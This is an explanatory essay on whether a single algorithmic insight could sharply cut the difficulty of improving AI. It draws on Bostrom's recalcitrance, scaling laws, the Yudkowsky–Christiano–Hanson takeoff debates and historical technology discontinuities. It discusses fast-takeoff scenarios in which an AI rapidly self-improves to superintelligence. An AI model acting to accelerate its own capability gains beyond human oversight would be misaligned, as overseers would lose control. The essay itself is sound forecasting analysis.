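# Algorithmic breakthroughs and sudden drops in the difficulty of improving AI

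## What would it mean for AI to become suddenly easier to improve?

Recalcitrance is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve. The higher a system's recalcitrance, the less capability a given amount of effort adds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term to ask how long a machine with human-level intelligence would take to move far beyond that level. He considered the possibility that AI's recalcitrance falls abruptly because researchers find a single missing insight.

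A developer can make an AI system more capable by using more computing power, using more or better data, or changing the method. The question of whether AI could suddenly become easier to improve is mostly about changes of method. Answering it requires measuring how much better one method is than another, and separating that improvement from gains due to more computing power or data.

### Bostrom's relation

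*Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the relation in words: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, wrote it in symbols:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the speed at which it grows. O is optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality, so that an hour from a skilled researcher counts for more than an hour from a novice. The effort can come from people or machines, including the system itself. R is recalcitrance. Doubling O or halving R doubles the rate of improvement. Within AI, Bostrom considered three routes to improvement separately: better algorithms, more content for the system to learn from, and more or faster hardware.

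The relation has no units, as Benthall pointed out. It is also "true by definition", in the words of *Superintelligence 6*, because for any rate of progress and amount of effort, recalcitrance is whatever number makes the two fit. No experiment could therefore refute it, but it is useful for tracking changes in difficulty. If a laboratory doubles its research staff at equal quality and its models improve no faster than before, recalcitrance must have doubled.

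How quickly an AI system improves depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes as the system grows more capable. Benthall worked through two cases in which the effort applied is O = αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is outside help. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, intelligence eventually grows by roughly the same amount each year. Benthall wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance. This appears to conflict with the reading group's summary, in which Bostrom expects diminishing returns from several ways of raising intelligence, including better diet and public health and, eventually, software emulations of human brains. Even so, Benthall's calculations imply that a fall in recalcitrance has lasting effects only if something keeps it low.

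### Training, compute and scaling laws

Today's general-purpose AI systems are built around language models, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer has the model predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in a passage of text, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The model's average error on text it has not seen is its pretraining loss, and lower is better. Post-training comes afterwards and includes practice on problems with checkable answers.

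Training compute is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation for pretraining, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

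A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as these inputs grow. Ho and colleagues started from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors due to having a finite model and finite data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from past training runs. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters would halve the model-size term, and another tenfold increase would halve it again. Each equal step of improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so researchers usually describe increases in compute as factors of two or ten and rarely as amounts added.

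### Compute as a common unit

Test scores are a poor measure of how much a new method adds. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave the example of a classifier that improves from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy. That is a much greater achievement than improving from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Scores on different tests are even harder to compare.

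Scaling laws offer a way around this because they link performance to compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) explains the calculation. Researchers train one model with the old method and another with the new method, using the same amount of compute, C, for each. They then estimate the compute, C′, that the old method would have needed to match the second model's performance. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

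A new method's gain can also be measured by how much compute it saves in reaching the old result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows when the two measures agree. On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, each method is a line. If the new line runs parallel to the old one, the gap between them is the same everywhere and one number describes it. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, so a method that looks minor in a small experiment can make a large difference at the frontier. A method whose gain changes with compute is called a scale-dependent innovation, and any figure for its gain needs to state the amount of compute it applies to.

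The accumulation of such gains is usually called algorithmic progress, which in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain, or the amount of compute the older methods would have needed to produce the same model. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a figure they presented as more speculative than their measurements.

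### A higher level, a steeper trend, or more effort

Suppose the accumulated gain from better methods doubles every year with steady effort, and something changes in year 3. The table shows the total under four assumptions.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One-time fourfold gain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
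| Lasting fall in recalcitrance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Doubled effort, same recalcitrance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

With the one-time gain, the total jumps in year 3 and then goes back to doubling every year, so the field stays two years ahead of the old trend. In Bostrom's terms, with improvement counted in doublings, recalcitrance falls to a third of its usual value for one year and then recovers. With the lasting fall, recalcitrance drops to half and stays there, so the total quadruples every year and the lead over the old trend keeps growing.

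In year 4 all three altered series stand at 64, so that year's best model alone is not enough to tell which change occurred. With another year of data, one can distinguish the one-time gain from the other two. The lasting fall in recalcitrance and the doubled effort have identical rows, so telling them apart requires knowing how much effort went in.

Records of effort can change how a chart of progress should be read. Hernandez and Brown cited work by Bloom and colleagues (2017) on the density of computer chips, which has doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The chart suggests constant difficulty, but by Bostrom's relation recalcitrance rose about eighteenfold, if the researchers were equally good. Effort in AI has also surged. In the figures that Hernandez and Brown collected, private investment in AI startups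 rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they thought this increase was probably important for keeping algorithmic progress at the pace they observed.

Money is a rough measure of optimization power. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of progress in the technologies, and finds surprisingly little connection. Effort and difficulty are also hard to separate in practice. Bostrom expected success to attract interest and investment, so a real fall in recalcitrance would probably soon lead to more effort.

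*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured algorithmic gains may come from growth in compute rather than from a stream of new ideas. If an innovation helps more at larger scales, and companies train ever larger models with it, the measured gain rises each year even if they discover nothing else. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the effect could be large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers whether algorithms would have seemed to improve more slowly if nobody had built the data centres. To the extent that they would have, a steep rise in measured algorithmic progress is weak evidence that AI has become easier to improve.

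Speed and suddenness are different. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes them by how well one could have extrapolated the progress from the earlier trend. Very fast progress can be smooth and predictable, and slow progress can come in surprising steps.

### Turning a gain into years of progress

A tenfold gain means little until one knows how fast methods were improving anyway. The conversion is short. Count how many times the compute needed for a fixed result must halve to produce the gain, and multiply by the time one halving usually takes:

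years of progress = log₂(gain) × halving time in years

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction, or about 3.3 halvings, would take about 27 months. A single discovery that cut compute tenfold would therefore deliver about 2.2 years of progress at once. Ho and colleagues made the same kind of conversion for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and estimated that it was equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

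The same gain equals fewer months of progress when the trend is faster. An eight-month halving time amounts to about 2.8-fold progress a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that represents its author's views and not Epoch AI's, gives a best guess of around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. One of the estimates it lists is twentyfold.

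| Size of the gain | Trend of 2.8× a year | Trend of 10× a year | Trend of 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 10× | 2.2 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
| 100× | 4.4 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |

Across that author's 80% range, a tenfold gain could equal anything from seven months to 3.3 years of progress. The rate affects which gains count as jumps, since a jump is a gain that arrives within months and equals at least a year of progress at the earlier rate. A threefold improvement qualifies on the trend of 2.8-fold a year, but on the trend of tenfold a year it equals only about six months of progress, and a jump requires a tenfold improvement.

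An average rate also doesn't show whether progress was steady or came in jumps. Halving every eight months amounts to an eightfold gain every two years, which could come from a steady run of small improvements or from a single eightfold discovery every other year.

These years count only algorithmic progress. Overall AI progress is faster because it also includes growth in compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a year of overall progress multiplies effective compute by about fifteen. At that rate, a tenfold gain would be worth about ten months. Calling a discovery "two years of progress" is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear which kind of progress is meant.

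### Abilities that more compute would not have bought

The compute-equivalent gain is meaningful only if the old method could have matched the new one with enough compute, and sometimes it could not. Davidson and colleagues give the example of software that lets a language model run code, store memories or browse the web. Without such software, a language model of any size could not do these things, so the ratio C′/C has no meaningful value.

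More often the old method could have reached the same result in principle, but only with an impractical amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown suggested that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken a thousand times the compute or more. Nobody ran that experiment, so no measured trend includes the saving. Their own method measures progress only after a system has first reached the target, so they believed it understates progress. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* reports that the estimated pace can vary by about a factor of ten between easy and difficult targets, because early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match the best recent ones.

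The numbers can also overstate an improvement, because a huge gain may only mean that extra compute was doing little on that particular test. Davidson and colleagues looked at Minerva, a language model with additional training on scientific papers, which answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. They calculated a gain of 1.2 million on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the same techniques gave a gain of 6 on a set of easier word problems. At one halving every eight months, the first gain would equal 13 years of progress and the second less than two. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high, and attributed this to the simple formula they had used to extrapolate the old method. Hernandez and Brown recommended plotting the whole curve of performance against compute when the ratio becomes extremely large.

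## Why might a single insight cut the difficulty sharply?

Bostrom described two ways in which AI algorithms could suddenly become much easier to improve. Researchers might find the last missing part of a design, or a general method might overtake the specialised methods in use. Idle computers could multiply the effect of either. Other writers have drawn on nuclear physics, human evolution and the structure of the brain to argue that AI could make sudden gains. Critics mostly accept that such gains could happen, but doubt that they happen often or on a large scale.

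### The last missing piece

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that if human-level AI is delayed because programmers have long missed one key insight, the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level" when they find it.

A single insight could cut the difficulty sharply if the parts of a system do little without one another. Imagine a system with ten parts that performs only as well as its weakest part. After years of work, nine parts have reached a level of 100. Nobody knows how to build the tenth properly, so it and the whole system are stuck at 1. More work on the other nine has no visible effect, and recalcitrance looks extremely high. Then someone has the insight that brings the tenth part to 100, and the system improves a hundredfold. That step may have taken no more effort than many of the failed attempts before it.

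The gain happens only once. When all ten parts are at 100, further progress requires improving all of them, so recalcitrance is high again. A longer wait for the insight makes the gain larger, because the other nine parts advance further in the meantime. Someone must also have funded those nine parts while they brought no visible benefit, which is more likely if they had other uses.

Katja Grace, who led the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6*, thought a single insight could conceivably cut the difficulty sharply, but that this rarely happens on a large scale. She also saw no particular connection with intelligence, since one could say the same of any unfinished project.

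The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that there is reason to expect such sharp drops to be rare. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to work out than the technology itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. In the ten-part system, someone would find a crude tenth part that works at a level of 5, then a better one at 20, and the whole system would improve with each. He expected AI's effect on the economy to be gradual in the same way, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

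Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that important technologies almost always have precursors, but denied that the precursors are nearly as useful as the technologies that follow. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not just slower versions of a working aeroplane.

The two therefore disagree about how a system's usefulness depends on how many of the ideas it has. Progress will look as Christiano expects if nineteen ideas out of twenty give 95% of the benefit, but Bostrom's leap is possible if they give almost none. Researchers can test this by removing parts from finished systems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports such tests for important innovations in language models. Removing any one of them made training less efficient but did not make the system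 useless. Together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The tests used little compute, so some parts might still become indispensable at larger scales.

### A general method overtakes a specialised one

In Bostrom's other route, recalcitrance can fall without a discovery at that moment. Suppose a system has two subsystems that can attempt the same problems, and it performs as well as the better one. One is a collection of specialised techniques that is already good but improves slowly. The other is a general method that starts far behind but improves quickly.

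In the table, a project spends 20 units of effort a year, 10 on each subsystem. The specialised subsystem gains 2 points a year, so its recalcitrance is 10/2, or 5. The general subsystem gains 10 points a year, so its recalcitrance is 10/10, or 1.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised subsystem | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
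| General subsystem | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Whole system | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The general subsystem catches up at year 5. Just before that, the project's 20 units of effort add 2 points a year to the whole system, so overall recalcitrance is 10. Just afterwards, they add 10 points a year, so overall recalcitrance is 2. It falls by four-fifths when the general subsystem overtakes the other, although neither subsystem has become easier to improve.

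Performance barely changes at the crossing, staying at about 50 points, but from then on it rises five times as fast. A year's progress at the old rate now takes about ten weeks. Unlike the last missing piece, which brings a one-time gain, overtaking lowers recalcitrance for as long as the general method keeps improving at that pace. If the project then moves all its effort to the general subsystem and the returns to effort stay the same, progress doubles to 20 points a year.

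Grace objected that this is a case of mistaking low recalcitrance for high. The general method was easy to improve all along, and the difficulty seems to fall only to someone who looks at the system as a whole. An observer tracking both subsystems in year 3 would have seen a 16-point gap closing by 8 points a year, and so would have expected the crossing two years later.

That forecast requires somebody to test the weaker method separately and take the results seriously. Bostrom suspected that people would not, because they tend to regard all systems below human level as stupid and so miss the progress among them. Neglected methods have overtaken others before. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in a 2025 essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was still neglected as recently as 2012. Overtaking therefore explains why a fall in difficulty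 might surprise people better than it explains why the fall would be unpredictable.

### Idle computers and unread text

Bostrom thought that hardware could have low recalcitrance, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. A system built on a new method could then improve very quickly after the method's discovery. Suppose researchers find a method that needs a tenth of the compute of the old one, and test it with a hundredth of the compute that a leading company uses. Their prototype performs like an old-style system with a tenth of the company's compute, so few people notice it. When they move it to a cluster as large as the company's, it performs like an old-style system with ten times the company's compute.

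The project has advanced a hundredfold in effective compute, but the world's best system has advanced only tenfold. The compute overhang makes the new method's rise more abrupt without making the method better. It adds to the best system's improvement only if the old method could not use the extra machines, or if the new method's advantage grows with scale.

Text could be a second overhang. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI might become much more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. Grace asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. She made the same point about hardware: if computers are cheap and helpful, a project would probably be using many of them already. Developers would exploit easy sources of improvement as they went along, leaving few by the time a system reached human level. She added that both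 kinds of overhang are one-off events anyway.

Grace was right about text in the case of language models, which acquired their abilities by training on enormous amounts of it. Compute is not going unused either, since companies have kept increasing the size of their largest training runs.

Another participant in the reading group tried to save the argument by suggesting that a system below a certain level might be unable to use a resource at all, for instance because it cannot read. The participant acknowledged that the sudden ability to read would then need its own explanation. However, a very different kind of AI could still benefit from an overhang, because the data centres built for language models would be available to run it.

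### Thresholds and human evolution

Yudkowsky's own argument, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is based on thresholds, where a small change in a design has a very large effect on what it does. His example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produced. While k was below 1, neutron levels rose a little after each adjustment and then levelled off. Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Once k reached 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

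The 57th layer was much like the ones before it, yet anyone extrapolating from the pile's earlier behaviour would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky used this example to ask whether improvements in an AI's intelligence would produce enough further improvement to sustain themselves, though he said he did not intend it as an argument by analogy. The kind of self-sustaining improvement he asked about depends on AI systems doing AI research. His argument from evolution is more directly relevant to algorithms.

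Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue against the view that each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more work because the easy ideas run out. If that view were right, evolution should have slowed sharply as brains improved, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this way of putting it "incredibly oversimplified", though he reached much the same conclusion from a longer analysis.

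Yudkowsky also compared humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, and the two lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only humans do science or build spacecraft. Our ancestors did not evolve a separate ability for each of these. He took this to mean that a fairly small change to a brain can produce competence across a very wide range of tasks, and that a similar change might exist for AI.

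Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering ability, and that a trait not under selection can change very quickly as a by-product. AI developers, he argued, aim directly at usefulness. If general ability is so useful, they will accept other drawbacks to get an early, weak form of it, and usefulness will rise more steadily than it did in evolution. Yudkowsky answered that the small change still had a large effect, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers can find it too.

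The human case is good evidence that general ability can grow much faster than the underlying design changes. But it is only one case, and we can infer little from it about how many useful stages developers would pass through on the way.

Yudkowsky made an earlier version of his argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. His essay "Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . ." describes three sources of sudden progress. In a cascade, one development opens the way to the next. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input, as in a chain reaction. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. In Bostrom's terms, an insight lowers recalcitrance in a single step and a cascade lowers it in several, while a cycle mainly adds optimization power.

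Hanson doubted that any one insight could cut the difficulty so sharply. In his view, "intelligence" just means being good at many mental tasks, which the human brain manages with a large number of well-honed modules. A machine that was good at innovation in general would need thousands of good modules, he argued, and there is no single place to improve them all. He compared one project inventing superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 trying to forge "industry" by himself.

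In nine years of AI research, Hanson had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Getting many details right mattered more. He also thought most progress in software came from cheaper hardware, because good ideas usually existed already and had to wait until computers could run them.

By 2021 Yudkowsky considered Hanson's view refuted, partly because GPT-3, a language model, could attempt a wide variety of tasks after a single course of training. This counts against the claim that a machine needs a separately built module for each ability. But it doesn't show that progress comes in large steps, because a general method can improve through many small innovations, each of which slightly raises performance on a whole range of tasks.

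### A core algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes went further than Bostrom and argued that a particular missing insight exists. He called it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and believes that language models lack it.

Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the human brain, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that can do what a cortex does. Byrnes concluded that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. He thinks enormous amounts of compute and engineering make up for its absence in language models.

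Byrnes expected an AI based on this algorithm to need about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. He used GPT-4 as his example, and a thousandth of its training compute would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He thought that once such an AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the future of language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes wrote that recalcitrance would be "quite low" throughout this range, so AI would improve very quickly even if nobody put more effort into it.

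The low estimate of remaining work comes from a difference in how language models and brain-like AI learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like AI would have to build up its own understanding, as AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes could think of no obstacle that would keep such an AI from becoming superhuman but still let it do something impressive. The AI would therefore seem unimportant until it was nearly finished. He argued that anyone who expects a smoother rise has to name a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove but allows impressive results in the meantime.

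Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed one in the comments: efficiency. An early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Closing that gap would take a while, and developers would run the inefficient version on large clusters in the meantime. Greenblatt expected somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. Developers would probably also combine the new algorithm with language models and with imitation of people, which would bring weaker results sooner.

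Greenblatt also doubted that a simple core means quick development. He thought a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern language models work, yet the field had needed many years to develop them. He estimated that even AlphaZero would need about 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play.

Byrnes replied that imitation would hold a brain-like AI back. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means instead of repeating it. He compared language models to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies a period in which language models do a large share of human work before anything replaces them, not the sudden arrival Byrnes had described.

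Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that help individually, because evolution proceeds by small changes that each have to be useful when they appear. If there were twenty of them, an AI with only some might be very expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person, and each of the rest could be hard to find. The same commenter conceded that a single innovation could still supply most of the value. A further comment compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Inventors developed steam engines in useful stages, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This is a reasonable answer to the evolutionary argument if researchers find the algorithm by copying the brain, but it is less convincing if they invent it themselves, because they would then keep the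 parts that already worked.

The cortex shows that an algorithm with its abilities is possible, but not that the algorithm is simple or that today's AI lacks it. One critic cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine-learning models have already captured many of the cortex's secrets. The critic also noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does. This suggests that they share a limit, and gives no sign that a far better method is close.

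Byrnes answered the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm by arguing that a large reward does not guarantee an early discovery. He conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are very large, but offered a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize.

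### How much room is left for better algorithms?

All of these arguments assume that a better algorithm could add a great deal. Benthall questioned this by asking what limits a system that tries to improve itself by changing its own software. He concentrated on prediction, which is useful for almost any goal, and modelled it with Bayes' rule. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after one has seen the data D:

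P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

A system can predict better in four ways:

- It can carry out the calculation more accurately, but nothing is more accurate than an exact calculation.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit that its hardware sets.
- It can start from a better prior, P(H), the probability it gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. Benthall argued that a system cannot improve its prior intelligently, because the prior is whatever it has not learned from data.
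- It can obtain better data. This has no known limit, but it requires interaction with the outside world.

Benthall concluded that purely algorithmic self-improvement would run out, and that a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data.

Benthall did not estimate how far current methods are from the ceiling, which matters more than whether one exists. If they waste 99.9% of their compute, a thousandfold gain is still possible. His argument about priors assumes a system that works on itself alone, but outside researchers can try many designs on real problems and keep the ones that learn best. A new architecture changes what a model learns easily, much as a new prior would. Benthall did not consider his argument decisive. It is a better reason to expect algorithmic gains to end eventually than to expect the next one to be small.

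### What the history of machine learning can settle

Evidence can test only some parts of this dispute. Bostrom's relation is true by definition, the overtaking example is arithmetic, and Benthall's ceilings follow from his model. The testable premises are about actual AI systems. They include whether the parts of a system are useful separately, whether some neglected method is improving faster than the leading one, how much available compute current methods leave unused, and how far those methods are from the best possible. The competing views imply different patterns in the history of machine learning.

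| View | What the record should look like |
|---|---|
| Last missing piece (Bostrom) | Long periods of little progress, then a gain far out of proportion to the latest effort |
| Overtaking (Bostrom) | A weaker method improves steadily in the background, then takes the lead and sets a faster pace |
| Yudkowsky | A few changes bring much of the progress, and their benefits extend to tasks that nobody was working on |
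| Hanson | Many small gains, most of them following cheaper hardware |
| Grace | Developers use up cheap sources of improvement well before human level |
| Christiano | Weaker working versions come before each major method, and surprises occur mainly where people had spent little |
| Byrnes | Each kind of method soon approaches its limit, and large gains come from a change to a new kind |

A record of performance alone is not enough to choose between these. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, disagreed about AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thought the program broke the earlier trend in computer Go with little new technology. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the break. He expected the trend to look much smoother after accounting for growth in research spending, from single programmers to a large team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, though he said he did not know the history in detail.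 In Bostrom's terms, Yudkowsky attributed the progress to a fall in recalcitrance, and Christiano attributed it to a rise in optimization power. Christiano's explanation implies that such surprises should become rarer as companies spend heavily on every promising method.

The history of language models may also be a poor guide to a different kind of AI. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) contrasts two views. The first is that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, and stay there until someone switches to a different approach. The second is that a great many improvements are possible, which take thousands of person-years to find and together add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes favours the first view. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and well-chosen training settings, improvements to the core learning algorithm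 have added up to less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

If that is correct, it counts against expecting a steady supply of large gains within language models. Byrnes takes it as mild support for his prediction, since a new kind of AI that quickly approached its ceiling would also mature quickly. He warns that he is not an expert on training language models and that the comparison is not strong evidence either way. His prediction would also be hard to disprove with any record of smooth progress, because he expects the new algorithm to need very little compute and not to depend on training data for its abilities.

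Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to measure. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but was not convinced it mattered. He expected almost any technology to have some quantity that changes smoothly, even if its practical effects arrive all at once.

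## How often do other algorithms and technologies improve in jumps?

Machine learning has a short history, so it offers only a few possible examples of sudden progress. Other technologies and older branches of computing have longer records, which give a base rate for how often to expect jumps before looking at AI in particular.

### Leaps in 38 technological trends

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for sudden leaps in the history of technology. They reported their results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they updated until 2020. They began with about ninety suggestions, according to their description of the methods (AI Impacts 2019). Many came in response to a bounty or to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs with an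 abrupt rise. For each technology they chose something to measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day. They ended up with 38 trends.

They measured each leap by how far ahead of schedule it came:

size in years = (gain since the last data point ÷ usual gain per year) − years since the last data point

Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years ago it stood at 600, and now a new invention takes it to 800. A gain of 200 units would normally take 100 years but took only 5, so the leap is 95 years. The researchers recorded leaps of more than ten years. They called a leap large if it reached 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

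| | All recorded leaps | Large leaps | Large and robust leaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Only ten events produced the 14 large and robust leaps, because one event can affect several trends. On average, a trend had one such leap per thousand years, and these leaps made up 14% of all the progress.

Nuclear weapons were one of the ten. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which represented roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They used a newly discovered source of energy and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material, but they also took an enormous effort. The Manhattan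 Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. It's unclear whether nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, came about differently. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed, so ships kept the record for the fastest crossing. When a modified bomber had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. This was the kind of overtaking Bostrom described. Someone could have predicted it by tracking the speed and range of aircraft, but not from the record for crossings alone.

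Many of these leaps were followed by faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a leap. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material brought a gain equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, and the rate then rose to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace described the link as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, progress often speeds up when a leap occurs.

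The sample is heavily biased towards leaps because the researchers searched for them. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how often leaps occur in similar trends. The count also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That leap equalled about 400 years of expected progress if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years if their growth had already been speeding up along a steeper curve, which fits the data better. However, the researchers examined some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed leaps at other times.

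### How textbook algorithms improved

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied computing more systematically, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input.

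Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because the first algorithm was too slow to use on all but tiny inputs. For the rest, how improvement compared with progress in computer hardware depended on n, the size of the input.

| Input size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Improvement of the median family |
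|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% a year |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% a year |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% a year |

One of the families shows why the size of the problem matters so much. The problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest total. The first algorithm, from 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had cut this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 they cut it to n. For a list of a million numbers, these three improvements reduced the number of steps by factors of about 1,000,000, 50,000 and 20. For a list of a thousand, the factors were about 1,000, 100 and 10. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any algorithm has to read the whole list.

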